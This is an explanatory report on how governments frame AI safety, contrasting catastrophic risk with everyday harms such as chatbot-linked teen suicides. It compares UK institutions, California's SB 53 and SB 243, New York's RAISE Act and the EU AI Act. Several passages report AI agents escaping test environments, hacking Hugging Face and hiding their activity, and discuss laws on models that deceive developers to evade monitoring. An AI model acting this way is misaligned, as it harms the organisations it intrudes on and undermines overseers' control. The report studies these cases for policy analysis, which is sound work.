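# Catastrophic risk and everyday harm in government approaches to AI safety

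## What are the two framings of AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research and public policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Governments took it up in earnest in 2023 and still have not settled which harms it covers. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, describes it as an emerging concept and reports that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the first of a series of international meetings on the subject, describes AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can be physical, psychological or economic, and can affect one person or the whole world. That definition covers almost any harm from AI, but a ministry with a limited number of specialists has to choose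 which harms to work on first, and two starting points have competed.

One framing is catastrophic risk, the chance that a single event or a chain of events causes mass casualties or very large economic loss. The usual examples are a biological weapon developed with an AI model's help, a cyberattack on a power grid, and an AI system that people can no longer stop. The other framing is everyday harm, or harm to particular people from AI in ordinary use. Examples include a teenager who dies after months of talking to a chatbot, a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice, and a hiring program that scores applicants from one ethnic group lower.

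Catastrophic risk and everyday harm are two framings of AI safety. A framing is a way of describing a problem that determines which harms count, who is responsible and which remedies seem natural. An official who starts with the risk of AI helping someone build a biological weapon will want models tested before release, since afterwards may be too late. That official will focus on the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. An official who starts with chatbots harming teenagers will think of age limits and product liability, and will focus on whichever company offered the chatbot to a child, even if the underlying model is not very capable.

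*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a paper on AI policy in Africa, uses different labels for a similar distinction: "proximate" and "structural" safety. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) add a third camp, the accelerationists, who want AI built fast and see regulation itself as the threat. Accelerationists matter politically, but they do not offer a ranking of harms.

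### How the two differ

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, addressed both catastrophic risk and everyday harm in London on 1 November 2023, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She acknowledged that AI-made bioweapons could endanger millions of people. She then described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples included a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (fabricated images), and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

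These cases differ from a bioweapon most obviously in size, but also in how often the harm happens, whether it has happened yet, whether anyone intends it, and whether anyone can name the victim.

One example is the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after forming a deep attachment to bots on Character.AI, a role-play service. Nobody intended the harm, and it fell on an identifiable person whose mother, Megan Garcia, could sue. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the company, its founders and Google had agreed to settle her case and four others. According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, the companies admitted no liability in her case, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the death. New suits keep arriving, and in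 November 2026 *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reported one from parents in North Carolina whose 13-year-old daughter had discussed suicidal thoughts with Google's AI for months.

An AI-assisted biological attack could kill thousands or millions of people. The attacker would intend these deaths, and the victims cannot be identified in advance. No such mass-casualty attack is on record, and the evidence about the risk, which comes from model tests and expert judgement, is unsettled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

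Smaller harms are much better documented than catastrophic ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, cites a monitor of news reports on AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Because software collects and sorts these news reports, part of the rise may reflect journalists' interest rather than more harm. Officials who work on everyday harm still have thousands of cases to study, while those who work on catastrophe must mostly reason from tests.

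A harm can rank high on one of the five scales and low on another, which causes much of the confusion in this debate. Voice-cloning fraud is frequent and small, but deliberate. A catastrophe from a runaway system would be enormous, and possibly nobody would have intended it. Some victims of everyday harm are also hard to identify, because a person whom a lending algorithm turns down may never learn why. A government that prioritizes frequent harms will therefore draw up a different list from one that prioritizes deliberate harms or harms with a known victim.

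Both framings include threats to "life and limb". A suicide after conversations with a chatbot and a biological attack both involve loss of life, but they differ in how many people one event affects and how often such events occur. A minister who promises to put lives before other concerns has therefore not yet chosen between the framings. The promise does lower the priority of discrimination and privacy, but that is a separate decision.

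### Four groups of harm

Each framing can be split in two. The everyday framing covers physical harm to individuals and rights harms, which are discrimination, loss of privacy and limits on speech. The catastrophic framing covers catastrophic misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop.

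| Group | Example | People per event | Has it happened? | Does anyone intend it? | Can anyone name the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to individuals | Suicide after chatbot conversations | One or a few | Yes, repeatedly | Usually not | Yes |
| Rights harm | Wrongful arrest after a false face match | One per decision, though one system may make thousands | Yes, repeatedly | Usually not | Often, if the person finds out |
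| Catastrophic misuse | Biological weapon | Thousands to millions | Not on that scale | Yes | Not in advance |
| Loss of control | A system that people cannot shut down | Unknown, possibly everyone | Only in small episodes | Usually not | Not in advance |

Some harms do not fit neatly into one of the four categories. Rough gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities. This is a rights harm that becomes a physical one when a doctor misses a disease. Fraud fits none of the four well, since it is misuse that takes money from one person at a time. Slow changes such as job losses are not single events and have no particular victim, so both framings tend to leave them out. Bengio and colleagues put them in a separate category, systemic risks.

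There is also no agreed point at which a harm becomes a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks risks by severity, starting with individual and local harms. Catastrophic risks threaten at least about 10% of the world's population, and existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Ten per cent is more than 800 million people, and legislatures that have defined catastrophe for AI have set far lower thresholds. Existential risks provide the strongest argument for the catastrophic framing, because societies usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents, and nobody can learn from an accident that ends civilisation. This is a reason to act early, but it does not show how probable such an accident is.

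Of the groups of risks, loss of control is the one for which the evidence has changed most. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for scenarios in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. In the summer of 2026, as Rough recounts, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) got out of a test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide their activity. This fell well short of the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe, but the intrusion was real, so officials can no longer treat loss of control as purely hypothetical.

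### How the division entered government

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Statement on AI Risk* explains in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier. The comparison grouped AI with risks that are handled by national security staff and through international agreements, and that few people would associate with a consumer regulator.

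Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government limited attendance to around 100 participants and focused the summit on two risks from frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing international forums and domestic policy, arguing that the summit should not duplicate work already under way there.

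Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important to address, but they singled out the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and built their joint agenda around frontier risk.

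On 30 October, before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak calling it a closed-door event preoccupied with remote risks. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. It cited people fired by algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. Amnesty International objected that Sunak had just promoted AI as a means of catching benefit fraudsters, despite research on how such systems discriminate. Criticism also came from the AI industry. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI told a panel that the emphasis on "frontier risks" narrowed attention to a few speculative dangers and ignored "more everyday risks".

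A more technical objection was to the word "frontier". If a frontier model is one that goes beyond today's best, then rules for frontier models never cover the products people already use. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made this point in July 2023, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted him calling the term "an undefinable moving-target". The British definition partly avoids this problem because it also covers models that match the most advanced ones, but it still leaves out the ordinary hiring or welfare software that the letter's signatories had in mind.

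In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch the week after the summit, Marsh treated the issue as one of power. He argued that whoever gets a government's attention gains influence, and that frontier risk already had rich backers. He compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million that a leading fund for civil society work on AI spends annually. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers all of the companies' lobbying and is weak evidence of which risks they stressed.

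The critics were right about the summit's stated scope, but less so about what people discussed there. The UK government's background paper had listed social harms alongside misuse and loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), one roundtable dealt with crime, online safety, elections and global inequality. In the chair's summary, the UK government described misuse and loss of control as particularly pressing, but also recorded suggestions that societal risks might pose an urgent threat to democracy and human rights.

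AISI, the institute that Britain founded at the same time as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also began with both kinds of harm on its list. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers set out four areas for its early tests:

- capabilities useful to attackers, for instance in cybercrime, biology and chemistry;
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
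- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The second area would have covered much of what the letter's signatories wanted, and ministers expected some of that work to draw on usage data and incident reports from after a product's release. But the list did not set how much staff time each area would get. The institute's mission, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, also emphasised new and unexpected risks over harms that were already well documented, such as biased hiring software.

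### How a framing becomes policy

A framing has an effect only once it reaches an institution. Oldenburg and Papyshev, drawing on the science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff, argue that shared visions of a technology shape "institutional agendas, funding priorities, and regulatory pathways". Their evidence is a close reading of three manifestos, which can show how people argue but not whether a ministry changed its spending as a result. Their list is still useful because the three items correspond to levers that anyone can check in public documents: a body's remit, a budget line and a legal threshold.

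A remit states what a public body may work on and what powers it has. AISI's founders gave it a broad subject but little power. It is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. If its staff found that a chatbot endangers teenagers, they would have to rely on someone else to act. Remits can also shrink for administrative reasons. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in the 2025 edition of their report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. For 2026 they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to complement a new United Nations scientific panel. British officials had made the same argument for the summit's scope, and it holds only if the other body covers the topics left out.

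A legal threshold is the condition that brings a duty into force. Marsh explains that the EU's AI Act sorts systems largely by use. It bans a few uses outright and requires "high-risk" systems, in areas such as transport or welfare, to meet set standards. A simple program that ranks welfare claims can fall under such a rule, but it would never meet a threshold based on mass casualties or the computing power behind a model. A law based only on uses, in turn, might not cover a frontier model with no sensitive use. Britain has so far not used legal thresholds to address either catastrophic risk or everyday harm. According to Rough, the Labour government promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models and has not introduced them. It obtained powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make AI safety regulations, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content,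 but had not used them by October 2026.

Funding is the least visible way for a government to shape AI safety, and often the fastest. Before any law or treaty, Sunak's government put £100 million into its Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, which Computer Weekly described as focused on risks to public safety and global security. In her London speech, Harris announced $200 million for work on discrimination, workers' rights and transparency, among other aims, but the money came from ten philanthropic foundations rather than the US Treasury. The source matters because public money pays for a government's own testers and computers, which determine which harms it can measure a year later.

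## How does the law separate a catastrophe from an ordinary harm?

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed two AI laws in the autumn of 2025. SB 53, signed on 29 September, deals with catastrophic risk from frontier models, and SB 243, signed on 13 October, deals with companion chatbots, the kind of product Sewell Setzer was using before his death. New York also has a frontier law, the RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in early 2026 around SB 53's definition of catastrophe. California's laws matter well beyond the state because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

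| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 243 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, same definition | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content shown to minors, users who take a bot for a person |
| Threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | None |
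| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| Money at stake | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
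| Who can sue | The Attorney General; employees in retaliation cases | The Attorney General | Anyone whom a violation injures |

### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

The enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage. The numbers are more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise from "a single incident", and in that incident the model has to be doing at least one of three things:

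- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list of conduct excludes some serious harms. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's network and directs it at every step, the attack falls outside the second item, even if sixty patients die, because the criminal is supplying human oversight. A truck bombing planned with a chatbot's help would probably fall outside the definition too, since ordinary explosives are not one of the four kinds of weapon. The statute also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in a company's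 share price.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The law uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, with the advantage that a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

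Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it, and they must follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a short report on each new model and report "critical safety incidents".

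The threshold for some critical safety incidents is far lower than 50 people. Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes one death or injury. So does theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if someone is hurt as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other reportable incident is a catastrophe itself. SB 53 therefore sets a high threshold for the harms companies plan for and a low one for some of the incidents they report. What a product says to a customer in normal use would not count unless a court read "loss of control", which the statute does not define, very broadly.

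The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Only developers above that threshold can face the penalty, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A person hurt in a catastrophe cannot sue under the act, although it leaves other law in place. The act does let the companies' safety staff sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger.

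The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's 50-person, single-incident definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed these on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party audits and whistleblower protection among the parts legislators dropped, and the fines are lower than in the original proposal.

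New York's law is still tougher than California's in two respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. DWT warns that both states' laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Congress has not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it, so for now the wording that the two states share is the closest thing the US has to a legal definition of an AI catastrophe.

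### A chatbot law without a casualty threshold

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers products based on what they do for the user, with no minimum number of victims or computing threshold. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. The law covers a start-up with three employees that offers a companion chatbot on a rented model, if it has users in California.

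An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent the bot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct.

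The word "knows" is a weakness in SB 243. A company that never checks ages could argue that it did not know a user was a minor, and the law does not require it to find out. The suicide protocol does not have this weakness, because it covers users of every age.

SB 243 relies on private lawsuits. Anyone injured because an operator broke the rules can seek a court order, damages and legal fees. The act itself sets no fine and assigns no agency to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) calls SB 243 the first companion-chatbot law with protections tailored to minors (New York already had a more general one) and notes that its right to sue has drawn attention because the damages could be large. Enforcement of SB 53, by contrast, depends on whether the state's elected attorney general decides to bring a case.

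### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year before he signed SB 53, a less strict bill on the same subject. SB 1047 targeted "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It would have imposed a form of liability on developers, and OpenAI was among the companies that opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

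Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting, yet would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

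Newsom's argument about where a system is used is close to the everyday framing, and SB 53 does not address it. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and also applies regardless of setting, but it requires less of covered companies. SB 1047's liability provisions and proposed state Board of Frontier Models are gone, leaving mostly planning, publishing and reporting duties. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, which is probably the best argument that Newsom was consistent. The legislature conceded part of his other point in the findings at the start of SB 53, acknowledging that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

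### Sixty deaths under two laws

Suppose a man makes a nerve agent with expert help from a frontier model, releases it in a railway station and kills sixty people. Suppose also that sixty people in California die by suicide over two years, each after long conversations with a companion chatbot that runs on the same model. The two laws treat these cases very differently, even though the number of deaths is the same.

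The nerve agent attack meets the definition in SB 53, provided that the model's help made a material difference and was not freely available elsewhere. More than 50 people died in one incident, and the model gave expert-level assistance with a chemical weapon. The developer has to tell California within 15 days, and from 2027 it would have to tell New York within 72 hours. If it believes that more people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. But the penalties are for failing to publish, failing to report, making misleading statements or departing from the company's own framework. A large developer that had published and reported everything required, made no misleading statements and followed its framework would owe nothing under SB 53 for the sixty deaths. SB 243 would not apply either, so the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence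 or product liability law.

The suicides fail the test in SB 53 for two reasons. First, there are more than 50 deaths, but they come from sixty incidents rather than one. The plaintiffs might argue that the real incident was one faulty update to the model, and a court might consider that argument because the statute does not define "incident" on its own. They would still lose for the second reason, which is that the statute does not cover the model's conduct. Holding a conversation is neither helping with a weapon nor escaping control. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but the statute lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

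Under SB 243, each of the sixty deaths could lead to its own lawsuit. Each family would have to show that the operator broke a rule, for example by having no protocol or by failing to refer the user to a crisis line, and that this caused the injury. The guaranteed minimum is $1,000 per violation, so one violation in each case would come to $60,000, though actual damages for a death would normally be far higher. If the operator complied with SB 243 and the user died anyway, the family has no claim under it, just as the victims of the nerve agent have none under SB 53. Both laws regulate what companies do beforehand, and neither makes them automatically liable for the outcome.

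Everyone would know about the attack on the railway station within the hour, whereas nobody may ever count the sixty suicides, even if companies file every report that both laws require. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and give details of their protocols, but they do not have to report deaths. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and a suicide after a conversation would not normally be one.

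A single-incident rule is reasonable for two reasons. First, some users of any popular product will die by suicide regardless of what it does. At roughly the American suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, a chatbot with 10 million users would have about 1,400 suicides among them annually even if it had no effect on anyone. A law that added up deaths "linked to" a chatbot would classify every successful one as a catastrophe. Second, a sudden mass-casualty event requires responses that a slow accumulation of deaths does not, such as emergency services and a warning to other developers within hours. This helps explain why SB 53 sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

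The rule still has a drawback, because harms from software can look separate but share a cause. If sixty conversations end in deaths because of the same flaw in the same model, the developer could fix that flaw once for everyone. Medicines regulators deal with this kind of problem by collecting reports of individual side effects and checking whether they exceed the normal rate. Fraud raises the same difficulty. A model that defrauded people without human supervision would be committing one of the listed crimes, but thousands of separate small thefts totaling more than $1 billion would not obviously be "a single incident".

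According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft of SB 53 had broader wording that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That might have included a long campaign of automated fraud. It would not have covered the sixty suicides, because the draft also required more than 100 victims and a dangerous capability. The final version halves the required number of victims but drops "scheme, or course of conduct", which limits it to sudden disasters.

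### Two tracks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both catastrophic and everyday harm. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which in principle covers a rare catastrophe and a frequent injury equally well. In practice, the Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for systemic risk.

The Act can class a system as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent check under EU law, such as many medical devices. It can also do so because the system's purpose is listed in an annex, which includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, decisions on welfare benefits and some police work. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data for bias,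 keep records and make sure that a human can oversee it.

The systemic-risk track depends on how capable the underlying model is. The Act as adopted presumes that a general-purpose model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below that threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

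The definition of systemic risk is also much looser than California's definition of catastrophe. It covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. Harm that builds up across millions of users can therefore qualify, at least on paper. The code of practice for these models narrows this by naming four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the list in SB 53, but manipulation does not. Of the four, manipulation is the closest to the harm a chatbot can do to a lonely user.

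The EU's threshold for a "serious incident" is one person. The amended text, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
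- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hiring program that unlawfully rejects women could cause a serious incident even if no one is physically hurt. No American frontier law has an equivalent provision.

If the sixty suicides had happened in Europe, each could count as a serious incident, but whether anybody had to report them would depend on the model. If the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider would have to report them, assuming that a harmful conversation is an "incident or malfunctioning". If it ran on a small model, the case would be weaker than in California, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk purposes. The operator would have to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and the Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting a child's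 vulnerability. But the Act has no specific rule about crisis lines or breaks, so California's duties to prevent these deaths are more precise, even though the EU's definition is better for counting them.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but they did not. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of simplifications called the digital omnibus (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Governments gave final approval to the AI part on 29 June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026).

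The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
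| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

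Officially, the rules were delayed because companies were still waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The arrangements for checking products and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were also late. The European Union concluded that starting on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date was worth. According to the preamble, the changes as a whole do not reduce the level of protection.

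Digital rights groups have called the package a rollback of fundamental rights. They have a point, at least on timing, because a person rejected by a biased hiring program in 2027 will not have the protection the 2024 law promised. European discrimination and data protection law still applies, but it mostly helps people who already suspect something went wrong, whereas the high-risk duties were meant to make companies look for bias before using a system.

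The sixteen-month delay matters more because it lets more products qualify for the exemption for older systems. High-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus makes clear that this exemption covers every further copy of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption may matter less for software that developers rebuild often, though much will depend on what regulators accept as a significant change.

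The omnibus postponed the EU's broadest protection against everyday harm but also added a narrow one with much heavier fines, so it does not simply favour catastrophic risk. It bans AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers apps made for the purpose, as well as general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Breaking one of the Act's bans can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for a provider that neglects systemic risk.

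The difference in timing between the two tracks probably reflects administration as well as priorities. The high-risk rules need working authorities in 27 countries and standards for many kinds of product. The systemic-risk rules cover a few companies, use a code of practice instead of formal standards, and have one supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. A government can get rules for a few frontier developers running much sooner than rules for every employer that buys hiring software, even if it considers both equally urgent.

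### The first test of the EU's powers over frontier models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus also made the AI Office, with some exceptions, the only supervisor of AI products built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. As a result, an office set up largely to oversee the most capable models is also responsible for some of the most popular consumer chatbots.

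The first cases are likely to involve loss of control. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had accessed three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error at a testing partner, which left Claude connected to the real internet when it should have been in a simulation. The attacks were fairly simple and exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords.

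On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, which KultureGeek says arrived on 24 November. Nobody has imposed a penalty so far.

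The companies may have a strong legal defence because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is doubtful whether a test that escapes into the real world by accident fits that description. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could also be treated as a failure to properly assess the risks of internal research.

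SB 53 is clearer on this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and large developers have to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. Although the law was written with loss of control in mind, it is less clear whether it required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion to California. The intrusion is not known to have killed or injured anyone, so the only provision that might apply is the one on models that deceive their developers. That provision covers deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

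## Why did the British and American institutes drop the word "safety"?

Britain and the United States each have a small public institute that tests frontier models. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and in June the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names didn't change any company's legal duties, but the two governments also revised the list of harms that each institute should study. "Security" covers a different set of harms from either "catastrophic risk" or "everyday harm".

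### What Peter Kyle asked AISI to study

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also kept loss of control on the list, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

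The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that his ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was already dealing with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for bias, and through its work on AI assurance (ways to check that a system is fit to use). He did not say that either programme would test frontier models before release, which is AISI's main job.

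Ministers gave two accounts of whether any of this was new. In the letter, Kyle described what the institute "will not focus on", as if announcing a decision. On the same day, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always" had. DSIT's press release for the Munich speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, both rules out a focus on bias and quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

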